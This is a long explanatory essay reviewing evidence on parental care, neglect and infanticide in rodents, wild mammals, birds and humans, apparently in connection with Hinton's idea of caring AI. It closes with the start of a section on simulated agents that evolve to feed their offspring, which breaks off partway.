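A CRH infusion can deliver more of the hormone than a rat would normally release, and it doesn't reproduce the rest of the stress response. More natural stress has similar but milder effects. In female rats and mice, it can reduce retrieval, grooming and nursing, and increase avoidance and neglect, but it leads to attacks on infants only in extreme cases.

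### How experience and motherhood protect care

Stress does not always have these effects. In the CRH experiment on virgin rats, earlier experience reduced and shortened the loss of care and prevented infanticide altogether. This protection was seen within a single experiment, whereas in the hunger studies it has to be inferred from two laboratories' results.

Autry and colleagues found something similar when they tested some females first with the light off and then with it on. These females cared for the pups in the first session and continued to do so afterwards, even when the researchers activated their urocortin-3 neurons. A single session of caring had apparently been enough to protect them from the effect of activation, so the team had to begin every experiment with the light on to see any effect.

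Mothers have usually had far more practice than that, and have also gone through the changes of pregnancy. Jamieson and Kohl call their care "remarkably resistant" to stress around the time of birth and to treatment with corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents. In the same review, they also write that stress can strongly disrupt parental behaviour, which is slightly at odds with this. Differences in how care was measured may explain some of the disagreement. A stressed mother might still be eager to reach her pups and carry them back to the nest, but nurse them less once there.

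Stress can also bring out care. When something threatens a mother mouse and one of her pups is lying exposed, she tends to run towards the pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing, even though this takes her towards danger. The response seems to depend on neurons that run from the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the MPOA. Those neurons are more active when a mother is defending her pups than when she is looking after them with no threat present. That may help to explain why the virgin "godmothers" cared for pups but did not defend them.

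## Observations of wild animals and comparisons between species

Infanticide also occurs in the wild, not just among hungry or inexperienced mice in cages. Lukas and Huchard collected field records for 260 mammal species in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies* (2014) and found that males killed infants in 119 of them. They later found infanticide by females in 89 of 289 species, according to *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* (Vanderheyden, Chaignon and colleagues, 2025).

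### What observers see and miss

Infanticide is quick and rare, so observers usually miss it. Vanderheyden and colleagues followed 38 female dogs in a Moroccan coastal town for 1,129 hours and filmed one case. Three other litters disappeared within days of birth while nobody was watching. *Intra-community infanticide in wild, eastern chimpanzees* discusses 35 killings by members of the infant's own community, and in 19 of them even the attacker's sex was unknown.

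Lukas and Huchard counted a species as free of infanticide by males only if researchers had watched mothers and young for more than three breeding seasons. This makes missed cases less likely, but still possible. If observers had a 10% chance of seeing a killing in any one season, they would have a 66% chance of seeing none in four seasons. But a single clear sighting was enough to count a species as infanticidal, so the true share could be higher or lower than 119 in 260.

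The numbers also depend on which infant deaths researchers call infanticide. Albert, Schiel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates*, reviewed 54 years of reports on monkeys, apes and their relatives. They found 135 reports of infanticide by males and 53 by females. But females also accounted for all 42 reports of fatal neglect, all 30 of fatal abuse, and 10 of the 11 in which an animal took an infant from its mother and the infant died. Including these deaths raises the female total to 135, the same as the male total. The reviewers suspect that researchers have been reluctant to use the harsher term, "infanticide", for females. They may be right, but counting neglect and attack separately is still useful because they have partly different causes in the brain.

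### Why males kill

Sarah Blaffer Hrdy proposed an explanation in the 1970s for why males kill infants, after watching langur monkeys in India. A nursing mammal often cannot conceive, but she becomes fertile again sooner if her infant dies, so a male who kills another male's infant may father her next one earlier. Lukas and Huchard could check this explanation's predictions across species.

For instance, a male gains no time by killing if the mother can't breed until next year anyway. Males killed infants in 28% of the 134 species whose females give birth about once a year, compared with 76% of 97 other species. The way a species lives also made a large difference:

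| Social system | Species sampled | Share with infanticide by males |
|---|---|---|
| Stable groups of both sexes | 112 | 66% |
| Solitary | 78 | 40% |
| Groups of females only | 31 | 23% |
| Pairs | 39 | 18% |

In species with infanticide, the top male typically fathered 67% of the young, compared with 35% in species without it, but he kept his position for only about two birth intervals instead of four. The shorter his time in the top position, the larger the share of it he loses by waiting for a mother to raise another male's infant. If a mother who raises her infant gives birth every two years, a male who takes over a group just after a birth must wait two years for his own offspring, which is half of a four-year tenure but only a quarter of an eight-year one.

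These last two comparisons are shaky, because they include only five or six species without infanticide. Species are also not independent cases, since two monkey species may behave alike because their common ancestor did. Lukas and Huchard corrected for this with a family tree of mammals, which they also used to estimate which traits had evolved first. Groups with many females per male seem to have come before infanticide. The researchers found no evidence for other biologists' proposal that the threat of infanticide had driven females to live in groups or to pair up with a protective male.

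Infanticide by males seems to have changed how females mate. Where females mate with several males, a male who produces more sperm fathers more young, so biologists use large testes as a sign of female promiscuity. In the reconstructed family tree, testes tended to grow after infanticide had evolved, and infanticide tended to disappear in lineages where testes had become large. Lukas and Huchard argue that it disappeared because a male who has mated with the mother risks killing his own offspring.

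Mating stops male house mice from killing infants for several weeks. If males of other species also treat recent mating as a sign of paternity, a female can protect her infant by mating with several males, because those that are not the father may mistakenly spare it too.

### Females that kill, and parents that give up

Vanderheyden and colleagues report from the 2019 comparison that most female killers are pregnant or have dependent offspring, and that killings by females are more common in species that live in groups or in harsh environments. The most likely evolutionary explanation is that killing removes competitors for food, space, milk or help.

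The filmed dog fits this fairly well. Both of the other females in the pack were pregnant when the victims' mother gave birth, and the highest-ranking female had disappeared six weeks earlier, leaving the ranking unsettled. Hunger, which makes virgin laboratory mice attack pups, probably wasn't the cause here, since the dogs were not especially thin and the killer did not eat all the pups.

Kinship does not reliably prevent these killings. *Social competition and selection in males and females* reports that female black-tailed prairie dogs commonly kill pups in neighbouring burrows, even when the pups are close relatives. This is consistent with Hamilton's reasoning, because a female's relatedness is 1/2 to her own pup but only 1/4 to her full sister's. Killing one of her sister's pups therefore helps spread her genes if it allows, on average, more than half an extra pup of her own to survive.

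Parents sometimes kill their own young as well. Vanderheyden and colleagues cite a study of free-ranging dogs in which a mother killed and ate two of her pups that were already ill and dying. Care could have done little for those pups, and eating them fed the mother. In many fish species, males eat some of the eggs they guard. *Parenting* mentions females neglecting or attacking their young when food is short or predators threaten.

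More often, parents let some of their young die, which biologists call brood reduction. The Nazca booby, a seabird, often lays two eggs but almost never raises two chicks. If both hatch, the older chick pushes the younger out of the nest, and the parents do not intervene. The second egg seems to be insurance in case the first fails. Giant pandas often have twins, but in the wild the mother usually raises one and abandons the other. Zookeepers have saved many abandoned cubs by secretly swapping the twins so that the mother nurses each in turn.

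Hinton's example is a mother who comes when her one baby cries. A panda with twins can be just as attentive to the cub she is holding while the other dies beside her. Her care for the first cub is still real, but an observer who saw only that cub would badly overestimate how safe her young are.

### Hrdy's langurs

Many biologists once took infanticide as a sign that something had gone wrong. In 1962 John Calhoun described an experiment in which he gave rats unlimited food and let them breed until each room held about 80 adults. Neglect, infanticide and cannibalism became common, and readers took the study as a warning about crowded cities. Moore (1999) recounts in *Population density, social pathology, and behavioral ecology* that Hrdy began studying langurs to look for the same effect of crowding in the wild.

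The langurs Hrdy watched at Abu, in Rajasthan, lived in troops of several females and one male. Bachelor males regularly tried to replace him, and whenever one succeeded, the nursing infants soon disappeared. But according to *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors’ Progeny by Replacement Mates*, Hrdy or a local informant saw only a few of the fatal attacks, and she inferred the others. Critics could reasonably ask whether males had killed the missing infants, or whether these males were behaving abnormally because people had crowded and disturbed them.

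If infanticide is a reproductive strategy for males, a male should not kill his own infant, the victim's mother should breed again sooner, and the killer should father her next infant. At Jodhpur in Rajasthan, langur mothers whose infants had been victims gave birth again sooner than mothers whose infants survived. At Ramnagar in Nepal, where langurs are less crowded, observers saw seven males make 25 attacks on 11 infants. Borries estimated in *Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs* that infanticide accounted for 31% to 63% of infant deaths there in the first two years of life.

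In 1999, DNA evidence ruled out the attacker as the father in all 16 cases with samples from both the male and the infant. In the four births that researchers could test after a killing, the presumed killer was the likely father. Four births is a small sample, but the males were evidently not attacking infants at random. Together with the comparison across mammals, this is good evidence that selection has favoured infanticide by males in at least some species.

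Crowding may still affect infanticide, which Moore argues happens by changing how easily one male can keep others out rather than by causing pathological behavior. At medium densities, one male can hold a troop alone until a rival abruptly replaces him, and infants die during these takeovers. At high densities, there are too many challengers to exclude, so several males share a troop. At low densities, troops are far apart, and a male may do better by staying with one than by wandering between them. A search for a linear relationship between crowding and infanticide would therefore find none. Moore's curves fit the langur data only loosely, explaining about a quarter of the variation between sites in the number of males per troop.

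Human disturbance can create the same opening. Leclerc, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *Hunting promotes spatial reorganization and sexually selected infanticide*, studied brown bears in Scandinavia, where hunters who shoot a resident male leave his range open to other males. If a newcomer then kills cubs, that response may be an evolved one even though the disturbance is unnatural.

Moore also points out that simple hostility to strangers, combined with a sudden takeover, could produce the same pattern in langurs without any plan to father the next infant. Ren, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs*, likewise suggest that males of two snub-nosed species killed infants more by accident than on purpose while trying to monopolise the females. Most experienced mothers who quickly accepted the new male kept their infants. Behaviour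 that kills infants by accident can spread just as well as deliberate killing if it regularly helps males breed.

Some cases still look like malfunction. Five of twelve killings at Jodhpur did not fit the strategy account, and the victims in these cases were more than eight months old. *The Older the Better* reports victims aged 248 and 404 days in a captive group of long-tailed macaques, where killing an infant could speed up the mother's next birth only if the infant was younger than about 215 days. The male who killed the older one had first gone after the youngest infant in the group, whose mother protected it, and then apparently turned on the next youngest. He may have been following a rule that usually works, such as attacking small infants after a takeover, in a case where it gained him nothing. This kind of explanation works less well for a mother monkey that fatally injures her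 own healthy infant.

### Care for the wrong infant

Birds can also mistakenly care for another species' young. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it for several weeks, during which it grows much larger than they are.

In experiments in the 1990s, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble partly explained how a cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to feed it. Reed warblers decide how much food to bring based on the total area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of calling. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth, but it calls about as fast as a whole brood of warblers. When the researchers put a single blackbird chick in a nest, the warblers brought it less food than they would have brought a cuckoo chick. When a loudspeaker beside the nest played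 cuckoo calls, they brought the blackbird as much food as they would have brought a cuckoo.

Normally, faster calling means more or hungrier chicks, so the warblers' rule works well unless there is a cuckoo in the nest. Oddly, though, warblers often reject a badly matched egg but accept a chick that looks nothing like their own. Arnon Lotem suggested in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks would be too risky. A warbler that learned from its first brood would do well unless that brood was a cuckoo, in which case it would accept cuckoos and reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Learning to recognise eggs is safer, because the bird usually sees its own eggs alongside the cuckoo's.

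Some animals even prefer a fake to the real thing. Niko Tinbergen found that an oystercatcher, a shorebird, would try to sit on a giant fake egg rather than one of its own. Biologists call this kind of exaggerated cue a supernormal stimulus. A preference for larger eggs might help a bird choose a healthy egg over a poor one, and since no oystercatcher lays a giant egg, there was no selection against preferring eggs that large. Likewise, activating certain MPOA neurons makes mice retrieve rubber pups, as *Parenting* notes.

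Monkeys have occasionally adopted infants of other species. One group of wild capuchins, for example, took in a young marmoset. Albert and colleagues suggest that the cues that attract adults to infants may be broad enough to work across species. They think these cues may also explain some of the cases in which a female takes another's infant and keeps it until it starves. She may find the infant irresistible but have no milk, or not know how to look after it. Experiments in mice also separated the desire to reach a pup from the ability to treat it well.

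Selection can favour care for unrelated young because of what the carer gains later, so adoption is not always a mistake. In *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, Beissinger and Berg (2024) studied small parrots in Venezuela. When a parent died and the survivor took a new partner, the stepparent was as likely to adopt the young as to kill them. Males that adopted went on to nest with the widow and started breeding younger than their competitors.

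### How easily selection changes care

Fathers provide care in only 3–5% of mammal species, and some of these species are closely related to others whose fathers do very little. Oldfield mice are monogamous, and both parents huddle with their pups, groom them and fetch pups that stray. Their sister species, the deer mouse *Peromyscus maniculatus*, is promiscuous, and the mother provides most of the care. Monogamy with care by both parents has evolved at least twice in this group of mice, according to *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice* (Khadraoui, Merritt and colleagues, 2022).

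To find out whether the difference was inherited or learned, researchers at Harvard University had each species raise the other's pups. When those pups grew up, they parented like their biological parents, not their foster parents. Behavioral differences between groups of animals are not always inherited. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* describes a large difference in aggression between island and mainland deer mice that showed no inherited component when researchers raised the offspring of both groups in the same laboratory.

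Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, then crossed the two species to find the genes involved. First-generation hybrids all have one set of chromosomes from each species. When these hybrids breed together, the chromosomes break and recombine, so each grandchild inherits a different mixture. The team had nearly 800 grandchildren, so for each stretch of DNA they could compare the parenting of mice with the oldfield version to that of mice with the other version.

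In a cross between two species of deer mice, 12 regions of the genome affected parental care, and 8 of these had different effects in males and females. Selection can therefore change how much fathers do without changing mothers to the same extent. It can also adjust one part of care separately from the others. One of the regions affected nest building and contains the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule related to oxytocin. That gene was about three times as active in the less parental species, according to *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*. Males of one species became much better fathers than males of the other without evolving a new kind of brain. Crosses like this one detect large genetic effects more easily than small ones, so more than 12 regions are probably involved.

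Males of a single species can differ nearly as much without genetic change. Some male African striped mice look after pups, while others ignore or attack them. *Agouti integrates environmental cues to regulate paternal behaviour* (2026) traces much of this variation to Agouti, a protein better known for its effect on coat colour. Males that had lived in groups had more active Agouti genes in the MPOA and gave less care than males that had lived alone. When the researchers raised Agouti levels artificially, males that had tolerated pups cared for them less and were more likely to kill them.

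Hunger and the food supply did not have this effect on Agouti, which responded to the mice's long-term living conditions. A male's treatment of a pup can therefore depend on his social conditions weeks earlier. The researchers conclude that males differ in how their brains regulate care, not in whether they are capable of it.

The natural purpose of this mechanism is less clear. A male in a crowded population might do better by competing for mates than by caring for young. But the animal behaviour researcher Neville Pillay pointed out in The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* that when wild striped mice live in groups, males help care for the pups. He also cautioned that it isn't clear how the laboratory housing corresponds to conditions in the wild.

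## Evidence from human parents

Human parents are the most informative case for Hinton's proposal because no other carers that we know of combine evolved care with general intelligence and such a changed environment. Unlike mice, people know that mating leads to offspring, and they can reason about almost anything else, including whether to have children at all. Most of them also live far from the conditions in which their care evolved, with contraception, infant formula, wages and police.

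Knowing what selection favours evidently doesn't make people pursue it. Couples use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that selection rewarded, and then look after the children they do have. Evolutionary biologists don't seem to be worse parents than anyone else. Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, describes carers as extending their own interests to include someone else's, without bargaining or expecting repayment. But human care sometimes fails, even fatally, and parents rarely provide it entirely alone.

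### Brain scans before and after birth

Pregnancy changes a woman's brain. Straathof, Halmans and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of a second pregnancy on women's brain structure and function*, scanned 40 women before and after a first pregnancy, 30 before and after a second, and 40 who had no children. In both groups of mothers, the brain's outer layer lost about 3% of its volume in the affected areas, which were much larger in first-time mothers. A program using only such changes could tell first-time mothers from childless women more than 90% of the time.

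The researchers suspect that the loss of volume reflects fine-tuning, since adolescents' brains change in a similar way, but the scans can't show what is happening to individual cells. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Mapping the effects of pregnancy on resting state brain activity*, also compared 40 first-time mothers with 40 childless women. These may well be the same women, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

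Servin-Barthet, Martínez-García and colleagues (2025), in *Pregnancy entails a U-shaped trajectory in human brain structure linked to hormones*, also scanned women during pregnancy. Grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's cell bodies, shrank until late pregnancy and partly recovered after birth, and these changes tracked oestrogen levels. Feller and colleagues give the sample as 127 pregnant women, 32 childless women, and 20 women whose female partners were pregnant. These 20 women also became mothers, but their brains did not follow the same curve, so it seems to come from pregnancy itself rather than from becoming a mother.

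Fathers' brains change as well, though less consistently. *The Paternal Transition Entails Neuroanatomic Adaptations* compared 20 first-time fathers with 17 childless men and found shrinkage in the fathers, mainly in one region towards the back of the brain. Saxbe and Martínez-García (2024), in *Cortical volume reductions in men transitioning to first-time fatherhood*, scanned 38 fathers and found shrinkage across the whole outer layer of the brain, but they had no childless men for comparison, according to PsyPost's *Fatherhood alters brain structure, increasing both bonding and mental health risks*. Daneshnia, Losse and colleagues (2026), in *The paternal brain*, scanned 25 fathers six times in the 24 weeks after birth and found that most of the shrinkage came in the first six weeks.

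A parent's brain activity may depend more on whether they are the main carer than on whether they were pregnant. *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes a study of male couples raising a child without a mother. The amygdala was about as active in these fathers as in mothers who were the main carer, and less active in fathers who were the secondary carer in a mixed-sex couple.

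### What a link with attachment can show

In questionnaires from Straathof's team, mothers whose brains had changed more reported stronger attachment to their babies and fewer symptoms of depression. This suggests that the changes are related to mothering, and researchers can use it to choose which brain regions to study next. It doesn't show that the changes cause attachment. A woman who is delighted to be pregnant may sleep, eat and spend her days differently, and that could affect her brain. Depression could also influence both the brain and the questionnaire answers. In Servin-Barthet's study, the mother's mental health helped explain the link between the recovery of her grey matter and her attachment six months after birth.

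The links between brain changes and parenting don't always run in the same direction either. In Saxbe's fathers, larger losses in brain volume went with stronger bonding but also with worse sleep and mental health. *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions* reports that better attachment went with larger volume in some regions at 12 weeks, while lower hostility went with smaller volume in others at 24 weeks. When researchers test many regions, dates and questionnaire scores, some links will appear by chance.

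Second-time mothers' brains changed less than those of first-time mothers, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on the measures of maternal behaviour. Straathof and colleagues suggest that the second-time mothers had already developed this behaviour. If so, the size of the brain change is a poor measure of how much a mother cares.

Volunteers for these studies are also unlikely to include the parents most at risk of failing, such as men who leave before the birth. Of the 25 fathers in Daneshnia's study, 20 were married and 21 had household incomes above €50,000.

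### Killing of newborns

*Infant Homicides Within the Context of Safe Haven Laws* (Wilson, Klevens and colleagues, 2020) counted 2,851 homicides of infants under one in the United States from 2008 to 2017, or about one for every 14,000 births. Of these, 81 happened on the day of birth. This is about two per million births, but the rate on that day was still at least 5.4 times the rate at any other time in infancy. The true number is probably higher, since some bodies are never found.

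Mothers commit most killings of infants on the first day of life. These mothers are typically young and unmarried, have hidden an unintended pregnancy, and give birth at home. Later killings more often involve a father or a mother's partner. They also more often involve a carer's frustration, mental illness or earlier abuse.

The mother of a newborn has just been through the hormonal changes that prepare female rodents to care for pups, but in people those changes evidently don't guarantee care. The pattern fits Trivers's theory, because a young woman without support may lose a lot by raising this baby and has many years left to have others. But fear of being found out would produce much the same pattern, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the statistics.

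### Neglect

In 2024, American child protection agencies identified 532,228 victims of abuse or neglect (7.2 per 1,000 children), according to CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026). Neglect made up 65.4% of the maltreatment, and 76.3% of the perpetrators were the child's parents. An estimated 1,773 children died. Infants are at most risk. Pennsylvania government (2026) lists 1,480 deaths from 48 states' reports, and 44.5% were of children under one.

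A yearly rate of 7.2 victims per 1,000 children understates how many children are maltreated at some point in childhood, because most of each year's victims are new. Wildeman and colleagues estimated in *The Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment Among US Children* (2014) that about one child in eight would be a confirmed victim by age 18.

These figures are a rough guide to how parents behave. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, warn that states define and investigate maltreatment differently. Since 1993, confirmed physical abuse has fallen by 63% but neglect by only 31%, perhaps partly because agencies now count cases they once didn't, such as newborns affected by drugs. A confirmed case of neglect doesn't show whether the parent was unwilling to look after the child, too ill to, or at work because nobody else could pay the rent.

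### Postpartum depression and psychosis

About 17% of mothers have postpartum depression, according to an estimate cited in *Traces of Parenthood but Not Pregnancy Loss in UK Biobank*. It is an illness, and most mothers who have it do not harm their babies. A depressed mother may be slow to respond when her baby cries, and may lie awake afterwards convinced that she is failing him. Her depression has weakened her care, but her distress about it suggests that she still wants him to be well.

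Postpartum psychosis is a different and much rarer illness, affecting one or two mothers in every thousand, in which a mother loses touch with reality. It occasionally leads to a killing. Phillip Resnick's *Child Murder by Parents* (1969) reviewed 131 cases of parents who had killed a child and classed about half the killings as "altruistic". These parents believed that death would spare the child suffering, which was often imaginary. Resnick relied largely on what they said afterwards, but if even some of them were sincere, wanting the best for a child doesn't protect the child from a parent's false beliefs.

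### Infant deaths in a Brazilian shantytown

The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes studied neglect under extreme poverty in Alto do Cruzeiro, a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil. In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), she reported that the women she interviewed had, on average, been pregnant 9.5 times and lost 3.5 children. She argued that mothers held back attachment until a baby seemed likely to live. They looked after the lively babies and let some of the weak, passive ones die, often without crying over them.

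This withdrawal of care resembles the famine case under Hamilton's rule, in which care can do little for the infant but takes a lot from the parent. The withdrawal was not always permanent. As a young health worker, Scheper-Hughes force-fed a starving boy whose mother had given up on him. He lived, and when Scheper-Hughes returned years later, he and his mother were devoted to each other.

In *Angels with Wet Wings Won't Fly* (1988), Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun had already objected to her earlier papers. In their own fieldwork in the region, they met mothers who had gone to great lengths to find treatment and accepted that a child was doomed only after clinics had failed them. Some mothers held back tears because they believed that crying would wet the wings of the dead child, now an angel, and stop it from reaching heaven. If so, an observer can infer very little about a mother's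 love from the fact that she doesn't cry.

Both accounts may be true of different mothers, and in both, poverty is a major cause of the deaths. When Scheper-Hughes described the same shantytown in *No More Angel Babies on the Alto do Cruzeiro* (2013), it had piped water and visiting health workers, and women had far fewer children. Few babies now died, and mothers expected each one to live.

### What happens when families get more money

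Too much changed in Alto do Cruzeiro to tell what effect money alone would have had. The closest human test of whether scarcity causes failures of care comes from natural experiments, in which some families receive extra income for reasons unrelated to how they treat their children.

Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from its oil wealth. Families receive the first payment for a baby born in December when the child is about 10 months old, but for a baby born in January they wait until the child is about 22 months old. The amount also varies from year to year. *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect* (Bullinger, Packham and Raissian, 2023) used these differences to compare otherwise similar families.

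In 2024, a programme called Rx Kids began giving money to every expectant mother in Flint, Michigan. The University of Michigan's *New research shows Rx Kids reduced infant maltreatment allegations in Flint* (2025) gives the amounts, and Cane's *Rx Kids associated with significant reductions in infant maltreatment investigations* reports the latest results. Cane is the programme's marketing manager, but the study appeared in the journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. CBPP, an American think tank, describes a similar study of tax refunds in California.

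| Extra income | What researchers measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska: $1,000 early in life | Referrals to child protection by age three | 10% fewer for neglect, 30% fewer for physical abuse |
| California: $1,000 in tax refunds early in life, low-income families | Confirmed referrals by age three | 3% fewer |
| Flint: $1,500 in pregnancy, then $500 a month | Investigations in the first six months | 32% fewer |

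In Flint, the share of infants under investigation fell from 21.7% to 15.5%, a drop of 6.2 percentage points. The estimated effect is slightly larger, at 7 points, because the share trended upward in 21 similar cities over the same period.

Extra money could reduce reports of neglect without changing how parents behave, because families can buy more food. That wouldn't explain the fall in physical abuse in Alaska. Bullinger and colleagues also estimate that $1,000 reduced deaths before the age of five by about 30%. This estimate is surprisingly large, and probably imprecise because few children die.

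The results support the idea that scarcity causes some failures of care, although most reported cases still occurred. Hunger caused the failures in the experiments on virgin mice, but these results don't show that it did so in human parents. Alaskan children whose families received more money moved less often, were more likely to still live with their mothers, and spent more time in the care of parents or relatives. Bullinger's team thinks less financial stress may also have helped.

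### Step-parents

The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reasoned that if care evolved to favour a parent's own offspring, step-parents should on average care less. They estimated that in Canada between 1974 and 1990, stepfathers beat children under five to death at a rate of about 320 per million children a year, compared with fewer than 3 for genetic fathers. They saw these killings as a rare result of weaker affection under the ordinary strains of living with a small child. They did not think selection had favoured the killings themselves, whereas it seems to have favoured infanticide by male langurs.

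A ratio of more than a hundred to one depends heavily on the estimated number of stepfathers, which official records measure poorly. Suppose that stepfathers kill ten young stepchildren in a year. If a census finds 50,000 young stepchildren, the rate is 200 per million, but it falls to 50 per million if a better survey also counts mothers' live-in boyfriends as stepfathers and finds 200,000 stepchildren.

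Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson repeated the British part of this work with newer data in *Child Homicides by Stepfathers* (2019). They put the risk to young stepchildren at about 16 times the risk to genetic children. Stepfathers of small children tend to be young, and young men are more violent. After adjusting for the father's age, the risk from live-in stepfathers was about 6 times the risk from genetic fathers. Above the age of four, stepchildren were in no more danger than other children.

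A Swedish study by Temrin, Buchmayer and Enquist (2000), *Step-parents and Infanticide*, found no extra risk to stepchildren. Daly and Wilson replied that it had pooled children of all ages. Most stepchildren are older, while most victims are very young, so pooling hides the risk to the few young stepchildren. When Daly and Wilson compared only young children, the extra risk reappeared.

Defenders of Daly and Wilson also point to violent households with both stepchildren and genetic children, where the stepchildren are usually the ones hurt. This is a strong argument, because the man's age, income and temper are the same for all the children. The extra risk to stepchildren is probably real, but much smaller than Daly and Wilson first estimated.

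It still isn't clear that relatedness explains the difference between genetic fathers and stepfathers. A genetic father has usually known the child since birth, while a stepfather may first meet the child at age two and be resented. In rodents, contact with infants can itself lead to care, and a stepfather has missed the months when most of that contact would have happened.

### Adoptive parents

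Adoptive parents, like step-parents, have no genetic tie to the child, and neither adoptive parent went through the pregnancy. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues compared the two groups in *Elevated Risk of Child Maltreatment in Families With Stepparents but Not With Adoptive Parents* (2009), using a national survey of Dutch professionals who work with children. Stepfamilies had more maltreatment than expected from their share of the population, and adoptive families had less.

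Adoptive parents also invest heavily in their children. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents* (2007), by the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell, used an American survey of about 13,000 families with a child in first grade. It found that couples who had adopted put at least as much money and time into their children as genetic parents did, partly because they were older and better off. Kyle Gibson's *Differential Parental Investment in Families with Both Adopted and Genetic Children* (2009) compared children within the same family and found that parents gave adopted children at least as much as their genetic children. Some of the extra help probably went to children who were struggling.

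Adoptive parents know that their child isn't biologically theirs, and they care for the child no less. Whatever cues first drew them to the child, their care no longer depends on a mistake about kinship, as a reed warbler's does when it feeds a cuckoo chick that it can't tell from its own.

Adoption shows that people can care fully for a child without relatedness or pregnancy, but it doesn't show how the average adult would treat a child they were simply handed. Adoptive parents are not a random sample of adults, because they wanted a child badly enough to go through months of interviews, and agencies turned some applicants away. Step-parents, by contrast, chose a partner who already had a child. Still, adoption is not a tiny exception, as CWLA reports that 46,935 American children left foster care for adoptive homes in the 2024 fiscal year.

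### Helpers, law and custom

Hrdy argues in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that human mothers evolved to raise children with help from others. A child needs roughly 13 million calories before it can feed itself, far more than a mother could gather while also caring for a new baby. A chimpanzee mother keeps her newborn to herself for months, but in many hunter-gatherer groups other people hold a baby from its first days. Hrdy thinks a human mother's commitment therefore came to depend on how much help she could expect, making a woman without help more likely than another ape to give up a newborn. That would also fit the circumstances of many mothers in Wilson's figures.

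In *Who Keeps Children Alive?* (2008), Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed 45 studies, mostly of populations with little modern medicine. Young children who lost their mothers were much more likely to die. But in nearly every population, at least one other relative also improved a child's chances of survival, most reliably the maternal grandmother. Fathers made less difference than one might expect.

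Paid helpers can sometimes do the same job. In a randomised trial in New York State, nurses visited some mothers from pregnancy until the child was two. *Long-term Effects of Home Visitation on Maternal Life Course and Child Abuse and Neglect* (Olds et al., 1997) reported that these mothers averaged 0.29 confirmed reports of abuse or neglect over 15 years, compared with 0.54 for mothers without visits. A later trial of the programme in England found no such benefit, perhaps because English families already had free visits from other health workers.

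The effect of law is harder to measure. By 2008, every American state let parents legally hand over a newborn at places such as hospitals. Killings on the day of birth fell by two-thirds between 1989–1998 and 2008–2017, but Wilson and colleagues found no clear link between a state's homicide rate and how long after birth its law gave parents to decide. Better contraception or less shame about unmarried motherhood could explain much of the fall.

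Custom can change parents' behaviour far more than this. *Sacrificed for Honor* (1993), by the historian David Kertzer, describes how parents in mid-nineteenth-century Milan left roughly a third of all babies at the city's foundling home. Many of these parents were married, and some came back for the child later. In the United States, parents have given up an estimated 4,100 infants under safe haven laws since 1999, or very roughly one in 20,000 babies. Human genes can't have changed much in 150 years, so nearly all of this difference must come from people's surroundings: wages, contraception, safe ways to feed a baby, and what the neighbours would think. A mother in Milan may have had much the same capacity for care as an American mother today, but she had to choose between her baby and her job at the mill.

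Children need a committed carer as well as good surroundings. In Bucharest, researchers randomly assigned 136 young children living in institutions either to stay there or to move to foster families. The institutions provided food and shelter, but staff worked in shifts and no child had a dedicated carer. *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) reported that by the age of four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. The foster parents were not related to the children, and the project supported them with pay and regular visits from social workers.

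## Experiments with simulated agents

Simulated agents let researchers make the kind of comparison that is impossible with real families, such as raising the same child twice, once with a parent who wants it to be well and once with a parent who only wants it to be quiet. Researchers also write the rule that decides which agents survive or what earns a reward, so they know what shaped the behaviour, while biologists studying mice have to infer it.

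The simulated worlds are tiny and the agents simple, so a result shows what can happen under one set of rules and is weak evidence about large AI systems. But the experiments cover three sources of care. Care can evolve because carers leave more descendants, a programmer can write it into the reward, or a programmer can add it outside the reward as a limit on the agent's actions.

### Parents that evolved to feed their infants

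Taylor-Davies and colleagues simulated agents that live on a grid of 100 by 100 squares, where plants grow at random. Each agent starts life with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 units at every time step and 1 more whenever it acts, and it dies if its energy falls below zero. Eating a plant adds 20 units. An agent with at least 85 units can produce one offspring, which uses 30 units. The offspring appears beside its parent and inherits a copy of the parent's neural network with small random changes.

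An agent can see the squares around it and tell which agents there are infants and which are its own offspring. It can feed an agent directly in front of it, which transfers one plant's worth of energy. Feeding does nothing for the feeder's own survival and delays its next offspring. A parent that breeds at 85 units of energy has about 55 left and needs at least two plants before it can breed again. If it feeds its infant once, it has about 35 left and needs at least three.

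In this simulation, a network spreads only if the agents that carry it live long enough to breed. Programs that imitate evolution usually calculate a fitness score for each agent instead and copy the best scorers. Because an offspring is almost a copy of its single parent, relatedness is close to 1, so by Hamilton's rule, selection favours feeding whenever the infant gains more than the parent loses.

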